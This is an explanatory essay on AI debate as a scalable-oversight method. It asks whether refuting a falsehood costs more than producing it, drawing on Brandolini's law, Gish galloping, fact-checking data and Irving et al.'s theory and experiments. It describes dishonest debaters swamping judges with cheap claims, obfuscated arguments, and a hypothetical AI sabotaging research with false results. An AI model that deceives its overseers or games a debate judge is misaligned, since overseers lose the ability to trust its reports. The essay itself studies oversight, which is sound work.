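# Does refuting a falsehood cost more than producing it? The asymmetry problem for AI debate

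## Two opposite claims about the cost of refutation

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They based it on what they called the central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

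In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini made the opposite claim on Twitter, writing that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The remark is now a well-known internet adage, known as Brandolini's law or the bullshit asymmetry principle. If it holds in a debate between two AI systems, the system defending the false answer has the easier job, and the method may favour the wrong side.

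Brandolini had been reading *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman's book on quick intuition and slow reasoning, just before he watched a television talk show with the former Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio. His remark became popular after a photograph of a talk he gave in May 2014 spread on Twitter. In 1845 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat had already complained that his opponents needed only a few words to spread a half-truth, while he needed long, dry treatises to show what it left out. Scientists have since taken up Brandolini's version. Climate Home News' *Climate scientists urged to fight back against ‘bullshit’* reports that the British environmental scientist Phil Williamson told readers of *Nature* that most researchers who had tried to engage with pseudoscientists online would recognise it.

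An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and no measurement supports that figure. In *Brandolini's Law*, an issue of the newsletter Effectiviology, Itamar calls the law a general observation rather than an empirical fact and accepts that it is sometimes wrong. He offers a weaker version that he expects to hold more widely: bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. Irving and colleagues are similarly cautious about their 2018 claim. They give some reasons for it, but say that whether it is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

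The two claims could both be true because they describe different settings. Brandolini was talking about public argument, which has no referee or fixed end, and where the person who made the false statement can walk away. Irving and colleagues were talking about a game with rules, an opponent and a verdict. Brandolini was also talking about bullshit, which is talk without regard for the truth, whereas a liar knows the truth and hides it. That difference matters less in AI debate, where the honest debater is defined as the one defending the correct answer and the dishonest debater as the one defending an incorrect answer, whatever goes on inside either system. It is still unclear how much of Brandolini's asymmetry remains under the rules of a debate game.

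### Why anyone would hold a debate

Developers train language models partly by rewarding good answers, so they need a way to judge which answers are good. Automatic tests can often do this for computer code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers rely heavily on ratings from human experts or other language models in areas such as creative writing or experimental design. A rater who cannot tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one will reward both.

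Irving and colleagues describe tasks that are increasingly hard for a person to supervise. On the easiest tasks, such as sorting images, a person can show the system what to do. On harder tasks, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. For example, few people could steer an oddly built robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. On still harder tasks, a person cannot check the answer even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong in a way the person cannot see, so that criticism would need to be criticised too. Debate continues this series of criticisms until it reaches a statement that the person can judge.

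Researchers call methods of this kind scalable oversight, meaning ways for a weaker supervisor to check the work of a more capable AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two older definitions, which differ in the limit they address. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote about making good use of limited human oversight, so the limit was the supervisor's time. Bowman and colleagues focused on ability in 2022, writing about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A debate has to deal with both limits. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer could not reproduce the reasoning it is assessing.

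*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that does research for an AI company inside a sealed datacentre. In about twelve hours, it produces something like a research paper that would otherwise take one to two weeks of human labour. The system might sabotage the research by reporting false results, but a reviewer who redid the work to check them would lose most of what the company had gained by delegating it.

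*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a rival method but describes debate as the leading protocol in the field. Debate is still a research proposal. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of scalable oversight protocol in production.

### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, as Irving and colleagues define it, a debate runs as follows.

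1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The reward is zero-sum. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses.

These rules don't reward truth directly. The judge's verdict determines the reward, so truth counts only as far as it sways the judge, and the judge's instructions matter a good deal. Irving and colleagues suggest the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debates are used for training, and afterward a user can ask a question and take the answer without a debate.

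"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which swings the judge back to Alaska, until the second debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements, so the judge's confidence is a poor guide to when the debate should end. It should end when one debater resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

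The debate also follows a single line of argument. The debaters don't list the beaches of Bali or the summer temperatures in Alaska, and a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through has conceded that Alaska was not the best answer and should lose. This keeps the debate short even when the full case for an answer would be enormous, but a debater who attacks the wrong point may not get to attack another.

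Experimenters have changed these rules in ways that alter each debater's task. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assigned each debater its answer in advance and had both write at the same time in each round. Elasky and colleagues used a proposer, which gives an answer and argues for it, and a critic, which assesses that answer and may agree with it. Both debaters can win or both can lose, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum.

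### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge who does well after a debate might have done just as well without the second debater. To test this, most experiments include a condition called consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, the judge can question it, and nobody opposes it. The set-up goes back to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the consultant had a 50% chance of arguing for the correct answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended it to experiments where a weaker language model is the judge.

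To make the comparison fair, Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once the incorrect one, so that the judge could learn nothing from which answer the consultant favoured. They also gave a consultant 300 words per round and each of the two debaters 150, so that the judge saw the same amount of text in both settings.

A judge who believed every consultant with an assigned answer would be right exactly half the time. That baseline is easy to beat, and some researchers think it is artificial, because assigning answers forces a capable system to defend ones it would never have given. Elasky and colleagues therefore used open consultancy, in which the system works out its own answer and then argues for it. A judge who believes everything in open consultancy is right as often as the system is, which for a strong system may be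 very often. So a debate result that looks impressive against a consultant with an assigned answer can look modest against one that chose its own. Both comparisons measure how much an opponent helps the judge, and don't directly measure the relative difficulty of lying and refuting.

### Five costs inside the word "refute"

Brandolini wrote about energy, and Irving and colleagues wrote about difficulty. Both treat several tasks as one, though different parties do these tasks and their difficulty can vary independently.

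Suppose the traveller has chosen Bali and asks whether she can be there by Saturday evening. The dishonest debater says yes and describes a six-leg journey: a train, three flights, a ferry and a bus, with times for each. But the ferry does not run on Saturdays.

The dishonest debater has to write six lines of text to make the claim, plus whatever it must add later to keep the journey looking possible in response to questions.

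The honest debater has to find out that the flaw is in the ferry leg, and may have to look up every other leg first. It can know that the plan fails without knowing which leg is false. For example, it might have good records showing that nobody who sets out when she does arrives before Sunday, which would make it certain that the plan fails but give it no idea where the flaw is.

Showing the flaw means getting the traveller to recognise it. That is easy here because the ferry company prints "no Saturday service" on its timetable. If the flaw were instead a forty-minute connection at an airport where the immigration queue usually takes an hour, the honest debater might find it just as quickly but struggle to prove it against a confident denial. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* describes the danger that a lying model can win by being more convincing than the truthful one.

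Discussions of lying and refuting easily leave out the judge's time. The traveller has to read the itinerary, follow the objection and look at the timetable. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, assume that a human checker has a fixed amount of effort, and that the checker's reliability depends on expertise and on how demanding each check is. In one of their examples, a conference organiser checks a single scheduling requirement, picked at random out of J, and so exposes a faulty schedule with a probability of at least 1/J. Likewise, the traveller who looks up one leg at random has a one in six chance of picking the ferry. She can check more legs, but in their model each further check leaves less effort for the others and gives her another opportunity to reject a sound plan by mistake. To save human time, Irving and colleagues would train a model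 to predict the human verdict and let it judge most debates. The outcome then depends on how good the predictions are.

The last cost is that of producing a spurious objection, which is a false but damaging-sounding criticism of a correct answer. Suppose the itinerary is sound and the honest debater is defending it. The dishonest debater needs only one sentence to claim that the airline has cancelled Friday's flight. The honest debater has to find the flight's status and show it to the traveller, who has to decide whom to believe. So a defender can be the one who has to refute a falsehood that took the attacker little effort to produce. Such objections can also arise without bad intent. Elasky and colleagues note earlier findings that AI critics sometimes hallucinate problems in the work they review.

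*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) made part of this separation in experiments. It measured three of a model's abilities separately: how good its answers were on average, how well it could pick the best of several of its own answers, and how well it could pick when guided only by the severity of the flaws its written critiques had exposed. A model could be good at picking but bad at critiquing, in which case it could tell that an answer was poor without being able to say what was wrong with it.

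### Three positions

Brandolini claims that refuting a falsehood takes more work than producing it. Someone can make a false claim in a moment, but whoever objects has to find the error and get other people to see it.

Irving and colleagues hold that lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game, because the liar has to defend a false position against an opponent who needs only one good line of attack.

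The remaining position is that the answer depends on whether anyone can find the flaw. An honest debater checking six legs of a journey will find that the ferry is the flaw, but with a million legs it might know that the plan fails and never find out where. In AI debate, researchers call this an obfuscated argument, which Buhl and colleagues describe as a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computation.

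## The case that refuting costs more than producing

### The speaker does not have to know

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) argues that an effective lie takes some preparation. A liar wants to put a particular falsehood at a particular point in someone's beliefs, so he has to think he knows what is true there and design the falsehood to fit the truths around it. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to how things really are, so he can skip this and make up whatever suits his purpose, some of which may turn out to be true. If a listener asks about the background, he can make that up too.

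A speaker can invent a statistic without doing any research, but someone who wants to refute it has to find the real figure or establish that nobody has ever collected one.

Frankfurt doesn't go quite this far. He writes that freedom from the liar's constraints makes the bullshitter's task more like improvisation, but not necessarily easier. Some nonsense also takes a lot of work to produce. A researcher may spend months fabricating a study, only for a statistician to notice in an afternoon that its averages are impossible. Frankfurt's account explains how a false claim can take almost no effort to make, which is enough for those who defend a weaker version of Brandolini's claim, that the asymmetry is common.

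### A short claim and a long correction

The anthropologist Eugenie Scott ran the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) tried to talk scientists out of debating creationists. She imagines a creationist telling the audience that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould has said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The claim takes one sentence, but the scientist then has to explain that Gould was talking about the rate of evolution, not whether it happened, and that a statement isn't true just because a famous scientist made it. Much of the audience may need some basic biology to follow either point. A flat denial, such as "there are no transitional forms", is even shorter, and answering it requires going through the fossil evidence.

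A speaker can also save effort by leaving the evidence to somebody else. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of slanted writing and propaganda techniques, gives the example of a commentator who wrote that people still questioned Barack Obama's citizenship because he had refused to release the original documents. The commentator offered no evidence about where Obama was born and put the burden of proof on Obama. The catalogue connects this move with Brandolini's law because people who make such claims can pretend they have done their part and leave others to disprove them.

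If the documents do appear, the commentator can question whether they are genuine. Frankfurt thinks the phrase "bullshitting one's way through" captures this, because it describes a programme of talk that continues as long as the situation requires. A liar who depends entirely on one falsehood loses when it is refuted, but a speaker with no attachment to any particular claim can move to another in a single sentence, and the refuter has to start checking again.

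### Many claims at once

Scott's best-known contribution is the term "Gish Gallop" for making these claims in bulk, after the creationist debater Duane Gish. In the debates she describes, the creationist could talk for 45 minutes or an hour, and the scientist never had time to answer more than a fraction of the claims. In a 2023 newspaper column that NCSE quotes, she says the galloper's information may be "accurate or not", which is close to the indifference to truth that Frankfurt describes.

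Answering only some of the claims doesn't help much, because the audience remembers the others. Scott calls this the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. A listener may accept that the creationist was wrong about radiometric dating, yet still want to know why the scientist never answered the question about polonium halos. American school debaters exploit something similar by speaking extremely fast, a tactic they call spreading, because judges find it easy to award a round to the side whose argument went unanswered.

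Suppose, to use invented figures, that a speaker makes ten false claims in one minute and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all takes 100 minutes, a hundred times as long as making them. A refuter who has only ten minutes can check one claim and has to leave the other nine unanswered.

This result assumes that the speaker needed no preparation, that no check settles more than one claim, and that the refuter has to answer all ten. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result a lot. If the speaker had spent 49 minutes choosing the claims, the ratio would fall from 100 to 2. Scott blamed the format for much of the trouble. She was happy to appear with Gish on radio, where she could interrupt him and question one claim at a time.

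### After the correction

A correct refutation still has to reach people. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) tracked 63 rumours on X that fact-checkers eventually took up. The median first fact-check came four days after the rumour appeared, and 32% took more than a week. By the time of the median fact-check, users had published 79% of the posts about them. The delay doesn't measure labour, since a fact-checker may spend most of the four days on other things, but a late correction has to undo beliefs that an early one could have prevented.

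*Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of fact-checking on social media and found that corrections by professionals and by volunteers both had moderate effects that were often short-lived. The corrections seldom strengthened the false belief. Readers generally trusted professional fact-checkers more, but the professionals were slow. Volunteers who attach notes to misleading posts were faster, but many of their notes never appeared publicly because contributors with differing views had not agreed on them.

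A false claim takes no extra work to repeat. *Slopaganda* (2025), an analysis of propaganda made with generative AI, cites research in which familiarity made a message more believable. A refutation requires its audience to follow an explanation, and their attention is limited. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc assume that a checker has a fixed amount of effort. The same assumption applies to listeners, who have less attention left for a fourth long correction after concentrating through three.

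A speaker may lose very little when their claim is refuted. Frankfurt observes that people usually respond to bullshit with an irritated shrug, whereas a lie would make them feel violated. Some speakers can even profit. *As Facebook abandons fact-checking, it's also offering bonuses for viral content* (Silverman, 2025) reported that Meta stopped working with American fact-checkers while it was revamping a programme that paid creators for high engagement. But platforms can also penalise false claims. An 18-month study carried out with the news agency AFP, and reported by Indicator, found that fact-checks on Facebook reduced engagement with false posts. During the study, Meta prominently labelled posts that fact-checkers had rated false and limited their distribution. So speakers lose little from being refuted mainly where nobody acts on the refutation.

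### What the measurements cover

Nobody seems to have measured both how long people take to invent false claims and how long others take to refute them. Most of the available figures cover only refutation.

*Specious Sites* (2023) reports that fact-checking a story takes hours, but takes this estimate from earlier research. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) timed volunteers and found that claims fell into two clusters. Volunteers quickly checked claims that common sense could settle, such as a report of a shark swimming on a freeway in Houston, while other claims needed a detailed investigation, so an average would describe neither cluster well. The volunteers were also bad at judging how difficult a claim was to check, and often relied on general understanding where a professional would have verified each detail. Their times therefore probably understate how long a careful refutation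 takes.

Fewer organisations now do fact-checking. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. More than 30 stopped during 2025 and only ten started.

Software projects offer much better records of what happens when claims become easy to write. Anyone can ask a language model for a bug report, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to work out whether the bug exists. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. Language models classified the reports and the maintainers' replies, and human reviewers settled the cases where two models disagreed. The share of reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

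They also describe the case of curl, a project that makes a data transfer tool. In January 2026, curl stopped paying cash rewards for reported vulnerabilities after the share of submissions its maintainers could confirm fell below 5%. At that rate, maintainers handled at least 19 bad reports for every real vulnerability.

In the wider data, AI-involved reports were more complete than other reports from the same project and quarter, but no more likely to be valid. Completeness was still a useful sign of a real bug. Across all reports with a definite verdict, maintainers confirmed 60.33% of those rated high for completeness and 38.14% of those rated low. Many of the reports included a reproducer (steps or code that should trigger the bug). Maintainers rejected 23.53% of the AI-written reproducers and 5.14% of the others.

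Liu and colleagues counted maintainers' actions, such as running a test or reading the relevant code, but did not measure hours. When a person had found the bug and used AI to help report it, maintainers took 0.46 more actions per report than usual. When AI had found the bug, they took 0.93 fewer, and 62.37% of these reports had no definite verdict. Some maintainers may have chosen not to make the effort to check, which leaves both true and false reports unresolved.

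These figures support Brandolini only in part. Among AI-involved reports with a definite verdict, the valid share rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter. At curl, the confirmed share had recovered to about 16% by April 2026, and by October its maintainer was describing the problem as "high volume, high quality". Reports that took little effort to produce still created a lot of work, but more of that work was fixing real bugs. Counting all of it as effort spent refuting false reports would exaggerate the asymmetry.

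The evidence on scientific reviewing is thinner. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) used salaries and review times to estimate that a human review of one proposal for time at a research facility costs $54.90. It did not estimate the cost of writing a proposal, with or without a language model, so it doesn't show whether reviewing costs more than writing.

### What language models have done to both sides

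Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure the ratio in *VEX-Bench*, using language models both to write falsehoods and to check them. They asked seven models for 5,880 misleading news articles on 60 topics, half invented and half made by distorting a true article. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the articles using web searches. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check.

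| Model that wrote the article | Writing, US cents | Checking, US cents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The average of 12.4 is close to Brandolini's order of magnitude mostly by luck. The cost of checking hardly changed between writing models, so nearly all the variation in the ratio came from the price of the writing model. Huang and colleagues used the same checker throughout, and a cheaper one would have lowered every ratio. Web searches, which they priced at 2.5 cents each, made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. Without them, the average ratio would have been about 4.4.

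Other features of the study may push the ratio in either direction. The averages leave out failed attempts, and models often refused direct requests for a false article, so producing one cost somewhat more than the averages show. But some checks gave no answer, because some articles attached invented claims to real institutions, and the checker could not settle these without an expert or unpublished data. The checking cost also excludes human labour and the work of convincing a reader.

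Machine checking can also be much cheaper than this. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that its own system, built on small language models, costs about $1 per 100 claims, compared with $3 for GPT-4o with web search. At one cent per claim, checking an article's central claim would cost less than generating the whole article cost, on average, with Huang and colleagues' models. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which checks reviewers' comments on scientific papers, matched the accuracy of GPT-5.5 at about half the cost. On price alone, it is hard to argue that language models have helped only the people who produce falsehoods.

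But a cheap verdict is useful only if it is right. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found significant weaknesses in fact-checking by language models, especially on factual statements and in less widely represented languages. It tested older models, and newer ones may do better. *HALLMARK* (2026) examined the narrower task of detecting bad citations. Checking a citation with a single query to a language model cost cents, and versions that could use tools cost two to five times more without a matching gain in accuracy. When most citations are genuine, many of those flagged as bad are genuine too. *HALLMARK* therefore recommends these checkers mainly where bad citations are common or where a person reviews the flagged ones afterward, which is the expensive step.

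Maintainers have been slower than reporters to use AI. Liu and colleagues found AI involvement in 3.40% of maintainers' replies in 2026, up from 0.07% in 2024 but still well below the rate in incoming reports.

The cost of persuading people is harder to estimate. The corrections in Brandtzaeg and colleagues' review came from professionals and volunteers, and a few of the studies found that readers resisted less when a correction confirmed what was true instead of directly refuting what was false. A language model can reword a correction at almost no cost, but how much people believe AI advisers is a separate question for experiments. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that a correction does nothing for a person who never sees it, however little it cost to write.

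### Carrying the principle over to AI debate

A debate between two AI systems removes some of these problems. The judge sees both sides, so any correction reaches the judge, and neither debater can quit. The argument that Brandolini's principle applies to AI debate therefore depends on the problems that remain.

The first is indifference to truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Frankfurt's account to language models and argues that it fits any process that generates assertions and is rewarded for sounding convincing, regardless of accuracy. No intention to deceive is necessary. Training by debate comes close to this description because the reward depends on the judge's verdict. A dishonest debater can try out claims and keep the ones that persuade the judge, without working out what is true.

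The honest debater is rewarded in the same way as its opponent, so it could answer nonsense with nonsense. That would remove the asymmetry in effort, but the judge would then have to choose between two unreliable speakers. For the debate to be informative, the honest debater has to put in the extra effort to check the other side's claims and explain what is wrong with them.

The honest debater also has to fit that explanation into a limited space. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, each debater had 150 words per round. Suppose, for illustration, that a dishonest debater uses them to make ten plausible claims of 15 words each, and that a proper answer to any one claim takes 75 words. The honest debater can then answer only two, and only if it makes no case for its own answer. More computing power would not help, because the honest debater may already know that all ten claims are false but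 lack the room to show it. A longer limit would also give the dishonest debater more room and the judge more to read.

The eight remaining claims cause harm only if the judge treats unanswered claims as true, as Scott's audiences tended to do.

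## The case that lying is harder than refuting a lie

The eight unanswered claims would not matter under the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Unlike a school debater, a debater under these rules only has to point out a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are. A speaker who makes ten false claims in a minute therefore gives the honest debater ten ways to win, and checking one claim takes ten minutes, while checking all ten would take 100.

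### One false statement is enough

This saving depends on how heavily a debater is penalized for a falsehood. The 2018 paper has no formal rule that a debater caught lying loses, but Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish a misleading statement once the other debater has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. Switching to a different line of argument also loses, so Frankfurt's bullshitter cannot escape by moving to a new claim.

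Under these rules, an honest debater doesn't have to answer claims in bulk or follow an opponent from one claim to the next. The honest debater still has to find at least one flaw and show it to the judge, and the judge still has to spend time on the debate. A dishonest debater can still raise a spurious objection, but may lose if the honest debater exposes it as false.

Honest mistakes can also hurt a debater. If it defends the correct answer with nine true statements and one careless error, its opponent can attack the error. Irving and colleagues considered using a separate agent for each statement, so that later agents would have no reason to defend an earlier agent's lie or mistake. The judge would then have to rate every statement individually, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner, just as an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes.

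The rule suits arguments in which every step is necessary. The six-leg journey to Bali fails if any leg fails. But a case that rests on ten separate pieces of weak evidence can survive the loss of one, so refuting one should not decide the debate. For such cases, Irving and colleagues would make debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. A judge may also keep believing a speaker's most moving point after the opponent shows that a lesser one was misleading.

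### Temple's objection to Brandolini's law

The writer Elliot Temple reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that people learn by proposing ideas and refuting them. In *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* (Temple, 2026), he argues that errors take priority over merits. An airplane can have many good features and still crash because of one mistake in the engine. One white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, which even a million black ravens can't prove. Criticism is therefore easier than proof, because a proof must cover every possibility and a criticism needs only one counterexample.

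According to an unsigned dictionary entry on Temple's ideas, people believe Brandolini's law because they think of arguments as scoring points. If every supporting argument adds ten points to a claim, a critic seems to need enough criticisms to take them all away. But if one decisive error refutes a claim, it doesn't matter how much effort went into producing the claim. A claim with no support is even easier to answer, since the critic can ask for a source. The entry allows for exceptions, because clear counterexamples are not always available and a liar who fabricates sources can make a critic spend real effort on research.

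Temple compares criticising a claim with proving it, whereas Brandolini compared refuting a claim with merely making it. Both can be right about the same claim. Anyone can write "all ravens are black" in seconds, but finding a white raven might take years, and no number of observations would prove the claim. Temple's comparison is more relevant when speakers have to defend what they say, as in AI debate, but it doesn't account for the effort of searching for a counterexample.

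A commenter on Temple's article objected that criticisms can be wrong too, and that even a single observation can be an error, like the canals astronomers once reported on Mars. Temple replied that a decisive argument doesn't have to be infallible and only has to contradict the claim, so that nobody can consistently accept both. In a debate, if one side cited a white raven to refute the claim that all ravens are black, the judge would still have to decide whether the raven was really white.

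### One path through the tree

If a debate lasted six turns and each turn allowed ten possible statements, there would be a million possible debates. The full reason for an answer may involve all of them, but the judge reads only the six statements of one debate.

Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about the paths not taken because strong debaters chose it, and they would have used a better reply if they had one. They compare this with Go, where the best opening move depends on an enormous number of possible games. A novice cannot evaluate a champion's move, but can watch two champions finish the game from there and count the score. The inference depends on the debaters' skill, since a weak debater may miss the best reply and lose with the correct answer.

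The same approach can shorten an argument that is one long chain of steps. A debater states the conclusion reached halfway through, the opponent chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this until one step remains. A chain of 1,000 steps needs about ten such choices.

A debate that follows one path also makes a liar defend the details. Irving and colleagues built a website where two human debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. Suppose an honest debater says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar has claimed the picture is of a dog, so he says the spot is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would continue above or below the spot, and the liar has to invent something else. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the honest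 debater reveals. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" against people who knew how to play, but they played informally and published no win rates.

Questioning of this kind puts Frankfurt's bullshitter under the same constraints as a liar.

### An opponent of equal strength

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a much stronger debater might be able to tell lies that its opponent could not refute. They would prevent this by having the same model play both sides, so that any skill it could use to build a lie would also be available to attack it. The model would improve by competing against itself (self-play), which would keep the two sides evenly matched.

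Lying and refuting a lie can differ in difficulty even when the two debaters are equally able. Two equally good chess players will not win equally often if one starts without a queen. The central claim is that the liar starts at this sort of disadvantage, and matching the debaters in ability doesn't show whether that is true.

Irving and colleagues also considered letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes before producing its output. They expected this to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater who could tell from the activations that its opponent was lying might still have to persuade the judge.

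In "AI Safety via Debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose a game in which neither debater has to lie. They hope that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies that neither debater could improve on by changing only its own. Training might not settle at such an equilibrium. The paper describes a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a version that has gone back to lying.

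### Counting primes by halves

Counting prime numbers is a case where a judge can catch a lie without being able to check the whole answer. There are 18 primes up to 64. Alice, the dishonest debater, says there are 19. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test all 64.

Alice must state how many primes are in each half of the range. The true counts are 11 and 7, so at least one of any two counts that add up to 19 must be wrong. Bob, the honest debater, names the half with the wrong count. Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

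| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 2 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 57 |

After six halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 is 3 times 19, and Alice loses. She could have put the error elsewhere but could not get rid of it, because each split had to add up to a total that was already too high.

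Suppose instead that Alice had truthfully said 18. Bob could still have disputed one of her counts, but she could have answered with a correct split at every step, and the last number would have proved her right. So this procedure defeats unfounded objections as well as lies, although an honest Alice has to supply six correct splits to answer an unfounded objection.

The judge saves little work with only 64 numbers. If the range contained every number up to 200 binary digits long, the judge would need 200 halvings and still only one primality test.

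Bob's work grows much faster. To choose the right half each time, he has to know how many primes it really contains, whereas Alice can make up a total without counting anything. Even in the small example, he would have to guess correctly six times in a row, a chance of one in 64. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers up to n binary digits long. For 200 digits, that is about 10^30 steps, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years.

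### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues generalise this example using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. Their argument uses three classes of problem.

- **P** contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Whether a number is prime is one of them.
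- **NP** contains the questions for which an algorithm can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. An example is whether a large number has a factor below a given size. The factor may be hard to find, but anyone who has it can check it by division.
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. A program can count primes this way by going through the numbers one at a time and keeping a running total. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is another example.

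PSPACE includes all of NP, and NP includes all of P. Most computer scientists believe that each class is larger than the one inside it, but nobody has proved this.

A judge algorithm H that runs in polynomial time can answer questions in P on its own. If one AI system may show it a proof, it can answer questions in NP. If two systems debate, with Alice making a statement x and Bob replying with y, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which asks whether Alice can say something that convinces the judge on question q whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another quantifier, ∃ for Alice or ∀ for Bob. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

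The proof relies on a standard theorem that any PSPACE problem can be translated into a formula of this alternating kind with a polynomial number of turns. If the true answer is "yes", Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob might say, and if it is "no", Bob has one to everything Alice might say. So when both play perfectly, the debater with the correct answer wins.

The theorem concerns who would win under perfect play and doesn't compare how hard it is to lie and to refute a lie. It gives the debaters unlimited computation, so Bob can always tell without effort which half is wrong. It doesn't cover debaters with limited computation. The judge in the theorem is slow but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem does show that, in principle, debate can work even when the judge can't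 work out the answer alone.

The method also requires a false step for Bob to find. Irving and colleagues consider a simulation that advances one moment at a time. If each step follows exactly from the one before, Bob can find Alice's false step by repeatedly halving the simulation, as he did with the primes. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is almost impossible. For example, nobody would object to one coin landing heads, but Alice could report heads 100 times in a row. Bob could point to the implausible total in that case, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a statistic always exists, and they left the problem open.

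### A judge with six pixels

In 2018, language models were too weak to hold useful debates, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six inked pixels chosen at random. On its own, it was right 59.4% of the time.

Two debaters then saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other an incorrect one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% without a debate and 85.2% after one.

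Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. Because the honest debater had to beat every lie, the improvement can't be explained just by the fact that choosing between two digits is normally easier than choosing among ten.

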